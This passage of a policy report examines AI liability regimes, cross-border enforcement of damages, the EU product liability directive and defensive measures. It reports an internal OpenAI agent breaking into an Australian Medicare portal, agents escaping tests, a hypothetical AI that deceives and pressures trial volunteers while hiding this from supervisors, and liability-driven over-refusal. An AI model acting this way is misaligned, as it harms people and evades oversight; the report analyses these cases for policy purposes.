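Ramakrishnan also thinks courts can make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it, he would let a jury infer from this alone that the developer was careless. On causation, he cites an American ruling that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

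Regulation can also help victims, because courts often treat the breach of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A country that requires developers to test their models therefore gives its courts a standard to apply. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), voluntary standards can have a similar effect. But following common practice does not always protect a company. The paper cites a 1932 American case that the owners of a tugboat lost because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

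The hardest cases involve harm that nobody knew how to prevent. Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with them, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too high, just as a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers should not escape liability because the exact way an AI agent caused harm was new or obscure.

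Ramakrishnan is probably right about models that a company knew to be dangerous. Weil's point is stronger when the whole industry releases models with similar risks, because a jury may hesitate to call standard practice unreasonable.

### How each rule treats misuse

Strict liability is hardest to defend when someone other than the developer misuses the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. If the developer had to pay for every theft of this kind, it might stop offering the lessons, even though nearly all the students are honest.

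The developer earns only part of what its model is worth to the public, but under strict liability it pays for all the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about safe doses of a common medicine. A good answer helps many people and earns the developer almost nothing extra, while one misuse could lead to a lawsuit, so the developer is safest if its model refuses too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

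Weil would deal with the wider benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy makes the developer richer without changing its decision about a particular question, because it would still save money by refusing to answer. Only a subsidy for each useful ability would fix this, and hardly any government could run such a scheme.

This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday uses, but it is weaker for an ability such as designing new pathogens, where the harm from one misuse could outweigh many benefits. A law could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, but it would be difficult to decide which abilities qualify. Attacking a power grid without human help surely would. Finding flaws in complex software is a harder case, because it helps both attackers and the people who repair the software.

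It is also uncertain how negligence law would treat misuse of AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare such cases to lawsuits against gun makers over mass shootings, which American states have treated very differently from one another. A court may decide that a developer could not have foreseen the misuse, although AI companies' own public warnings make that harder to argue. Nuclear law offers a clearer precedent. According to Kierans and colleagues, operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would make developers liable if inadequate security allowed someone to steal a dangerous model and cause harm with it.

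### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can encourage more care than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. A company that would lose everything under strict liability has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. Under negligence, extra care might persuade a jury that the company should pay nothing.

He gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes. The table adds the cost of each programme to the damages the developer can expect to pay, which cannot exceed its $5 billion. The last column covers the case where courts excuse any developer that runs at least the advanced programme.

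| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected total under strict liability | Expected total under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Ramakrishnan's argument works here, because the developer chooses the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence. But he also claims that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, which the figures don't support. A developer with the basic programme never expects to pay more than $60 million in total, so it will not spend $200 million to escape liability. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one and accept the risk of losing a lawsuit.

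The comprehensive programme is nevertheless the best for society. Its cost plus the expected harm comes to $400 million, compared with $1.05 billion for the advanced programme. No rule about compensation can make this developer choose it, but a regulator could require it.

### A model bill for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its model bill in July 2026. The bill treats developing a frontier model like other extremely hazardous activities, such as blasting, but only if the model causes catastrophic harm. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or build up over twelve months, so a series of smaller attacks might count.

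Only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be liable. Start-ups, universities and companies that merely use a model would be exempt, and a frontier developer could not shift its liability to them by contract. If several frontier developers contributed to the harm, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own.

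A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from a copy or modified version. Requiring foreseeability brings back one of the questions that make negligence cases difficult, but without that requirement a developer might have to pay for harm from uses that nobody could have foreseen.

The bill avoids having to define which abilities are abnormally dangerous, because liability under it depends on the size of the harm instead. But it applies strict liability to the disasters that developers are least able to pay for. The largest AI companies could probably pay for $1 billion of damage, so the bill would work best for harms near the bottom of the range it covers. Its main provisions do not require insurance, and they leave smaller accidents to existing law, including one that killed three people but could easily have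 killed thousands.

*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) offers a more general test for when to use strict liability. The test considers what kind of risk remains after a company has taken care, who can reduce that risk, and who can insure it. By this test, strict liability suits many ordinary accidents better than the largest catastrophes, because a developer may be unable to insure against a catastrophe even though it can reduce the risk of one.

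### Making developers pay for near misses

A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, and nobody can sue after human extinction. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil therefore proposes charging developers for such risks earlier. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay victims punitive damages, meaning money on top of compensation for their losses.

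He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

| Part of the award | Calculation | Total |
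|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 100 people × $100,000 | $10 million |
| Punitive damages | 0.2% × $1 trillion | $2 billion |

Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages. With help from expert witnesses, the jury would estimate how large a risk the developer should have foreseen when it released the system. The sum would be larger if preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and smaller if it would have had little effect on that risk.

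In this simple form, the developer's expected payment equals the full risk only if a warning case is certain to occur. If releasing the system had a 10% chance of leading to such a case, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could correct this by awarding $20 billion, but that is twice the largest typical insurance policy and could bankrupt a developer.

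American courts normally require proof of malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they rarely allow punitive damages that are a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts could change the requirement to prove malice or recklessness, but he prefers legislation because developers would then know the rules before anyone was hurt. A country whose courts do not award punitive damages would have to introduce them through legislation.

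### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not release a model unless it could afford a policy or raise enough money from investors to cover the risk itself. He suggests combining this with licensing, so that the regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and base the required cover on that estimate.

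Insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem in the first worked example. If the developer with $2 billion had to insure against the full $10 billion of harm, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $300 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. Spending $100 million on the precaution would save the developer $200 million in premiums, so it would have the same incentive to take care as a developer that could pay for the full harm.

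An insurance requirement encourages a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken it. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that insurers may have less influence over their customers than people assume. Insurers might also refuse to cover a risk that is extremely large and hard to estimate, and the requirement would then become a ban on releasing the model. Some people would welcome a ban, but a government should choose it deliberately.

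Premiums would also affect developers that underestimate the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that wrongly believe their models are safest. Such a company would not worry much about a possible lawsuit, but it would have to pay a high premium immediately.

Some people would model AI liability on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues say a cap could encourage AI developers to accept strict safety standards in return, but point out that it does nothing to reduce the harm a disaster could cause. Weil rejects the model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do this for an AI system of any level of ability, so developers should face the cost of the worst outcomes.

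### Whether warning cases will come

Punitive damages deter a developer only if it expects smaller harms to come before a catastrophe. Weil accepts that his proposal would fail if developers and their insurers were confident that such harms would be rare, but he sees no strong reason to expect this.

AI agents escaped from tests in 2026, which suggests that small failures are fairly common. Hugging Face could in principle sue OpenAI over the break-in, and under Weil's proposal a court could consider how much worse the break-in might have been. But the most dangerous systems may give the least warning. A more capable system in the drug trial might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage.

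Developers might also prevent the small harms without reducing the large risk. Suppose a $5 million filter would stop an AI system from lying to patients, while a $50 million research programme might stop it from deceiving people in general. A developer that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would buy the filter, which would reduce accidents but leave the system just as dangerous.

Weil proposes making punitive damages depend on how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. If a cheap filter could have prevented the harm without making a catastrophe less likely, the award would be small. This avoids rewarding developers for superficial fixes, but it leaves them with little reason to work on the deeper problem. Insurers would have to provide that reason, and they could do so only if they could tell superficial fixes from deeper ones. Weil admits that cases like this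 might call for other policies.

### Whether liability would stifle software

Dean Ball, who co-wrote *The Race Worth Winning* with Anton Leicht, gives the main economic objection to liability in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Software companies have mostly escaped liability because their contracts disclaim it and courts are more used to dealing with physical injuries. Ball thinks this freedom helped make software the main source of American growth for two decades, and that lawsuits could bring its dynamism to "a dramatic halt". He points out that COVID vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches also benefited from limits on liability.

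Ramakrishnan offers some support for this worry. He thinks liability has probably driven useful products such as vaccines from the market. After the United States protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits, companies developed several new vaccines.

Weil replies that strict liability discourages a product only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. He also argues that regulation would hold back innovation at least as much for the same gain in safety, because officials would make some rules too strict and others too lax. His first reply assumes that the developer receives most of the benefits, which Ramakrishnan disputes.

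Another disagreement is over how much courts' errors matter. Weil says that juries do not have to estimate risks exactly, as long as their mistakes don't lean in one direction. But Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that errors make lawsuits unpredictable, and that this unpredictability discourages companies from entering a market or inventing things. A start-up may not survive an award that is ten times too high, though a large developer can, because other awards against it will be too low. This is a good reason to exempt small companies, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does, and to set some safety standards in advance.

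Ball defends the present system, though he expects courts to weaken it anyway, and he also proposes compromises. One would protect companies from lawsuits if they followed the industry's best safety practices. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such protection would give developers less reason to improve on those practices, which are still at an early stage.

Ball's more original idea is to let AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and their business customers, with terms that depend on the risk. A hospital might have to accept more of the risk than a florist would. One of his readers objected that contracts don't settle the central question of who should pay when the injured person has no contract with the developer. Ball's scheme could include compensation for such people, but they would have no part in negotiating it.

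Ball accepts that his contracts are unsuitable for catastrophes. He thinks liability also has little effect on such risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme costs. If he is right, the worked examples overstate how carefully a real company would respond to a 1% chance of ruin, and a government has more reason to require precautions or insurance directly.

### Harms that lawsuits do not reach

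Some harms are too widely spread for anyone to sue over. If AI-generated lies change the result of an election, no voter can prove a personal loss. Weil gives another example. One developer publishes details of its model, competitors catch up, and a leading company then cuts corners to stay ahead. If the leading company has an accident, a court could not reasonably blame the developer that published the details.

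Liability also gives companies too little reason to share safety research, as Weil explains in *The limits of liability* (2024). Once a developer publishes a better way to control its models, competitors can use it for free, so the developer bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Prizes and public funding can make up some of the difference. Liability also has less influence on governments that use AI, because many are immune from lawsuits and their officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

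## Recovering damages from a developer in another country

Liability makes a developer careful only if the developer expects to pay. A victim in Lyon who sues a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou needs a court that will hear the case, a law that makes the developer liable, evidence from the developer's files, and a way to collect the money. If any of these is missing, the developer may pay nothing.

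In the earlier example, a $100 million precaution made a $10 billion harm 2 percentage points less likely, which saved the developer $200 million in expected damages. If victims have only a 40% chance of collecting, the saving falls to $80 million and the developer skips the precaution.

The chance can fall that low even when every step is likely to succeed. Suppose a court has a 90% chance of accepting the case, the victim then has a 75% chance of proving it, and a foreign court has a 60% chance of enforcing the judgment. The overall chance of recovering damages is about 40%. Raising the chance of enforcement to 90% would increase the overall chance to 61% and the saving to about $122 million, enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

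### Finding a court and a law

Courts often accept a claim because the harm occurred in their country, even if the defendant acted elsewhere. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), Australia's High Court let a Melbourne businessman sue an American publisher in the state of Victoria over an article stored on servers in New Jersey, because people had read it in Victoria. That was a defamation case, but a court could reason similarly about an AI agent that runs in Texas and damages a computer in Melbourne.

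A court that accepts cases too easily may not help the victim if its judgments can't be enforced abroad. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets French citizens sue foreigners in France even when the dispute has no other link to the country. An American court may then refuse to enforce the judgment because it thinks the French court had no good reason to hear the case. A government writing a liability law would do better to base jurisdiction on links that foreign courts respect, such as a local office or local sales.

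The court must also decide which country's law applies. Under the 2007 Rome II regulation, which covers most of the EU, this is usually the law of the country where the damage occurs. For defective products, it is usually the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there. A strict liability law in the victim's country can therefore apply to a developer in California.

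Victims can avoid the enforcement problem by suing in California instead. But American states have their own tests for deciding which law applies, and a California judge might apply California's rules even if they are more lenient than those of the victim's country.

### Getting evidence from abroad

A court in Lyon can order a Californian company to produce its test results and internal messages, but it cannot send officers to search the company's offices. It can ask American courts for help under a 1970 treaty on taking evidence abroad.

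A more direct method is Section 1782 of the US federal judicial code, which lets someone involved in a foreign lawsuit ask a US court to order a company in its district to hand over documents. The judge may refuse or narrow the request, but American disclosure rules are broad, so a foreign victim may get more documents from OpenAI this way than they could from a company in their own country.

Evidence in China is harder to obtain. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. A Chinese developer that refuses to produce its records may therefore be complying with Chinese law.

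### Enforcing the judgment

If the developer has enough property in the victim's country, a local court can seize it. Otherwise the victim must ask a court in a country where the developer has assets to enforce the judgment. The main treaty on such requests is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) of the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an organisation of governments that tries to make countries' rules for cross-border disputes more alike.

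The convention bars the second court from reconsidering who should have won. But it covers only judgments that meet certain conditions, and several of those conditions fit AI cases poorly.

| Rule in the convention | Effect on a claim against an AI developer |
|---|---|
| A judgment for injury or property damage qualifies if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country of the judgment | A developer can argue that it acted in California, even though the harm occurred in France |
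| This route covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property | Lost money and deleted files do not qualify |
| Claims about privacy are outside the convention | A victim of leaked medical records cannot use it |
| Courts may refuse damages that go beyond the actual loss | Punitive damages may stop at the border |
| Courts may refuse a judgment that would infringe their country's security or sovereignty | A government could try to protect a strategically important developer |

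A judgment can qualify in other ways, for example if the claim arose from the work of the developer's local branch, though a local subsidiary that is a separate company does not count as a branch. A judgment can also qualify if the developer argued its case without disputing the court's jurisdiction, but a well-advised developer will dispute jurisdiction first.

The convention's rule on punitive damages would weaken Gabriel Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses. In his drug trial example, a foreign court could choose to enforce only $10 million of the $2.01 billion award. The convention also doesn't cover administrative matters, so a regulator could not use it to collect a fine.

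Neither the United States nor China has joined the convention. The United States signed it in March 2022 but has not ratified it, and China and Australia have not signed. HCCH's list of parties (2025) contains 33: the EU, 26 of its 27 member states (all but Denmark), the UK, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Andorra and Montenegro. The number was the same in March 2026 (*HCCH Monthly Update*, 2026). In September, HCCH's secretary-general, Christophe Bernasconi, said he hoped China would join more of its conventions (Shao, 2026, *GGI shares similarities with HCCH's multilateralism*).

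The convention leaves countries free to enforce foreign judgments under their own law, and American states often do. Most have adopted one of two model statutes. Under California's version, courts enforce final foreign judgments for money, with exceptions that include unfair foreign courts, a lack of jurisdiction over the defendant, and conflict with public policy. An ordinary award of compensation from a country with independent courts therefore has a reasonable chance of being enforced, and the hardest argument will probably be about jurisdiction.

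Congress could stop American courts from enforcing foreign judgments against AI companies. In 2010, it passed the SPEECH Act, which stops those courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech.

Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, which means that the other country's courts would enforce a Chinese judgment. They used to require proof that those courts had already done so, but guidance from China's highest court relaxed this requirement in 2022. A Chinese court can still refuse to enforce a judgment that it considers harmful to China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and it might well refuse a large award against a leading AI company on that ground.

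Arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides the dispute, has a more widely accepted treaty, the New York Convention of 1958. More than 170 countries have joined it, including the United States, China and Australia. But arbitration needs both sides' consent, and a stranger hurt by an AI agent would have no agreement with its developer. A government could require developers, as a condition of sale, to agree in advance to arbitrate with anyone their systems injure. Even then, the United States and China apply the treaty only to commercial disputes, and their courts might not count a stranger's injury as commercial.

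### When a government is behind the system

A foreign government can usually claim immunity from lawsuits. Many countries make an exception for commercial activity, and another for injury or damage that the foreign government causes on their territory. It is unclear whether the second exception covers harm caused through the internet.

In 2017, an American appeals court dismissed a claim by a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The American statute required the whole wrong to take place in the United States, and the court found that part of it happened abroad. A foreign ministry that ran a harmful AI agent from its own capital could use the same defence.

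A private company that works for a government has a weaker claim to immunity than the government itself. When WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the foreign governments it had acted for. Another American appeals court rejected that argument in 2021. An AI developer that sells to armies or intelligence agencies may therefore be liable for its part in any harm even when its customer is immune.

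A claimant who wins a case against a government may still not be paid, because separate rules protect most state property, such as embassies and military equipment, from seizure. The Hague convention leaves all these immunities in place and does not cover the activities of armed forces and law enforcement.

### A defendant inside the EU

The EU avoids much of this problem for ordinary products by making certain companies inside the EU liable too when a manufacturer is based outside it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, extends this approach to software. Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026.

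The new law treats software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, even without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability. When one company builds a product on another's model, the model would probably count as a component, and the victim could then sue both companies if a defect in the model caused the harm.

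If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the victim can sue a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch for the product, though few AI services use one. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name a defendant in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. An online marketplace can become liable in the same way, but only if it led consumers to think it was selling the product itself or controlled the seller.

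When a developer sells an AI service directly over the internet, its representative may be the only one of these defendants that exists. The AI Act already requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, but courts will have to decide whether that representative also counts for damages claims. Representatives may also have little money, so a government that wants claimants to be able to recover damages should check that at least one of these defendants can pay, or require insurance.

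The directive also deals with evidence held abroad. If a victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A European judge therefore does not need an American court to compel disclosure, because a developer that withholds evidence may lose on the question of defect.

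Other presumptions help victims when the technology is hard to understand:

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
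| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The defendant can try to disprove any of these. It also has two defences that matter for AI. One is that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The other is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may be true of many failures of frontier models. Member states may remove the second defence for particular categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest. They must notify the Commission and wait up to six months, according to the final text published by Lexaris. A member state worried about frontier models could therefore remove the defence for them alone.

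Misuse by a third party does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, but the victim still has to show a defect. For example, a model that teaches programming is not defective just because someone who learned from it later commits theft.

### Which losses the directive covers

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies or public bodies. The kinds of loss are limited too.

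| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured by faulty diagnostic software | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| An AI agent ruins a home computer | Yes, even if the owner sometimes uses it for work |
| An AI agent deletes family photographs | Yes, but if a free backup exists there may be no loss to compensate |
| An AI system damages a hospital's servers or records | No |
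| An AI agent loses its user's savings | No |
| A chatbot leaks personal data or a hiring tool discriminates | Not by itself, though other laws may apply |

Victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). But the directive excludes financial losses, which matters more for AI agents that shop or manage money. In October, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), and the directive would not help them.

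The limits on covered losses also weaken the developer's incentive. Suppose that $4 billion of a $10 billion harm consists of injuries and damage to private property, and the rest is lost business. Even if every covered victim collected in full, the precaution would save the developer only 2% of $4 billion, or $80 million. The developer would have the same incentive if it faced a 40% chance of paying for the entire harm. Victims of the other losses would have to rely on negligence or contract law.

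Member states generally may not make the directive's rules stricter or milder, but they may keep or create liability on other grounds. The directive gives the example of strict liability for operators of genetically modified organisms. So a member state could probably make developers of frontier models strictly liable because the activity is dangerous, without calling their models defective.

### How far member states have got

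Many governments are late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from an international law firm, counted the following:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland |
| First steps taken | 7, including Austria, France and Ireland |
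| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament scheduled the final vote on its new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky.

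Under EU law, a person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until the member state has written it into national law, so victims can lose their claim if the state is late. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to sue the state for the delay, but both routes are less certain than a claim against the manufacturer.

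National versions of the directive also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make it easier for victims to rely on the presumptions when proof is difficult. Courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this wording.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December. Models already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, which leaves it unclear whether software counts as a product. This will matter less each year because developers replace their models often.

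### The Medicare breach

An AI system can cause trouble abroad without anyone having bought it, as an Australian case shows. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and obtained public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

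OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and the message took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The harm shown so far is small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that there was no evidence the agent had accessed personal information or that the breach had spread through the agency's network, though investigations were continuing (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had deleted data or kept access to the system. *Breached!* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been affected. The clearest loss is the cost of investigating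 the breach and securing the portal.

Australian law offers several possible claims, but none fits well.

| Claim | Who could bring it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The government | Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, such as staff time |
| Trespass to goods | The owner of the server | The tort developed for physical interference, and the owner may have to show that OpenAI meant to interfere |
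| Breach of confidence | The government | It would have to show that disclosing or using the files harms the public interest |
| Serious invasion of privacy, a claim available since June 2025 | Individuals | The agent apparently saw no personal information, and the invasion must be intentional or reckless |
| Defective goods, under the Australian Consumer Law | Individuals | OpenAI never supplied this agent to anyone, and nobody was injured |

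Negligence is probably the government's best claim. The government could argue that OpenAI should have known its agents might enter systems without permission, and should have restricted or monitored this one. OpenAI could reply that the government could have protected itself by fixing the portal. Australian courts give weight to that argument when a loss is purely financial, because they consider how vulnerable the claimant was.

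Product liability fits badly because it is based on a bargain with the public, in which a company profits from selling a product and in return pays when the product turns out to be unsafe. Australia's consumer law covers software, but it applies only if the manufacturer supplied the goods in the course of business. Here the agent worked for its own developer, and the victim was a stranger. It is also hard to say what safety people are entitled to expect from an experimental system that nobody outside the company knew about.

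The new European directive would not have helped either. It excludes public bodies and data used for professional purposes, and OpenAI could argue that it never placed the agent on the market. The directive also covers products that a company puts into service without selling them, but only if they are first used in the EU. A court would have to decide whether an agent in California is "used" in Europe when it enters a European server. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that some members of the European Parliament have called for new liability rules to close such gaps.

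Criminal law has a similar problem. Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Australian computer crimes generally require intent, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in. Australian courts can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but prosecutors would need evidence from inside the company.

The government could also sue in the United States, where it would not have to enforce an Australian judgment. The main American law on computer intrusion lets victims recover the cost of responding to a breach if that cost exceeds $5,000 in a year. But it too requires intentional access, so an American court would have to decide whether a company that only asked its agent to do research intends what the agent does.

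Even if Australia won, an award covering, say, a $5 million response would probably be too small to matter to OpenAI, which has billions in revenue. A law could make developers liable for unauthorised access by any agent they run, whether or not they sell it, and set a minimum payment for each incident. It could also increase the payment for each week the developer waits before telling the victim. That would give developers a reason to look for incidents quickly, provided they also had to pay for incidents that others discovered first.

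### Whether strict liability drives developers away

Weil warns that one country's strong liability law may lead developers to move to countries with weaker rules. He adds that foreign developers would still be liable for harming people in the strict country, but that victims may be unable to collect if the developer has few assets there. He suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's liability judgments.

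A country with no frontier laboratory to lose has less to fear from developers moving abroad to avoid strict rules. Smaller AI companies might still leave, which is a reason to exempt them. Moving a laboratory also does not remove the developer's liability for harm to people in the strict country. To escape that liability, the developer would have to move its assets out of the country and perhaps give up its customers there.

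Large developers have reasons to keep assets in the countries where they sell. They need local offices, data centres and bank accounts to serve big markets, and courts can often order local customers to pay victims the money they owe the developer. Suppose a developer keeps $3 billion in the victims' country and victims have a 40% chance of collecting the other $7 billion of their damages abroad. They can then expect to recover $5.8 billion, and the precaution saves the developer $116 million. With these figures, local assets of about $1.7 billion are enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer.

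This works better in a large market. In the earlier example of market access, a country with 20% of the developer's sales brings it a profit of $3 billion a year. A $10 billion judgment would take a little over three years of that profit, so the developer would probably pay to stay. A country with 1% of sales brings $150 million a year, so the same judgment would take 67 years of profit. The developer would leave, and the victims would get only what the court could seize before it left.

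A court judgment from one EU member state is enforceable in the others, so an Estonian victim can collect from a developer's bank account in Ireland without relying on the Hague convention. A small country outside the EU could instead require developers to keep insurance or a deposit in the country, at least for the most dangerous models, though a costly requirement might drive developers away.

Neither solution works against a foreign company that publishes an open-weight model and does no business in the country. If someone used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital might win a case against the company in a local court but never collect the damages.

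Large companies can also keep most of their money out of reach, for example by selling through a local subsidiary that sends its profits abroad each month. Regulators can look for this in company accounts before any accident. If a developer's local sales grow while the assets of its local companies stay close to zero, the threat of damages is probably weaker than the law makes it appear.

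## Building defences and getting the models they depend on

Defensive measures can prevent a hospital from losing its patients' records, whereas a lawsuit comes only after the loss. But frontier models are now among the best tools for finding security weaknesses, and a country that does not build them has to ask foreign companies for access.

### What a country can do by itself

Software makers fix a flaw by publishing a patch, but everyone who runs the software then has to install it, which is often the slowest step. In March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm later used. Two months later, the worm still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A government can shorten this delay by keeping a list of the software its hospitals and ministries run and setting deadlines for urgent patches.

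Operators of hospitals and power grids should also assume that some attackers will get in. They can separate the computers that control equipment from the ones staff use for email, keep backups offline and practise working by hand. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of an attack that stops its work for 20 days. If good backups cut the stoppage to 4 days, the expected loss falls from 2 days a year to 0.4, the same reduction as lowering the chance of an attack to 2%.

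Screening DNA orders is a defence against biological attacks. Suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks apply whichever AI model helped the customer, but they have gaps. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Updated software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. A country can require its own suppliers to screen orders, but it cannot stop someone abroad from ordering elsewhere.

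If a dangerous pathogen gets through, the damage depends on how fast the health system reacts. When cases double every five days, an outbreak noticed 20 days earlier is a sixteenth of the size when the response begins. Testing waste water can give early warning. The first COVID vaccine authorised after large trials came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut that to 100 days.

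When an organisation detects and reports an incident, others can learn from it. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident. This requirement doesn't help if the operator never notices the break-in. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, 83 days after it happened.

| Measure | Harm it can prevent or reduce | What it leaves open |
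|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Hacking, by people or by escaped agents | Flaws nobody has found, and machines nobody updates |
| Protecting infrastructure | Long stoppages after an attack | Theft of data, which backups cannot undo |
| Screening DNA orders | Misuse of a model to make a pathogen | Suppliers that don't screen, and laboratories that make their own DNA |
| Preparing health systems | The spread of any outbreak, whatever its cause | Illness before the response starts |
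| Detecting and reporting incidents | Repeated or continuing attacks | Damage done before anyone notices |

None of these measures does much about a product that harms its own users, such as a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. Conditions of sale and liability are better suited to that problem.

### How long defenders have

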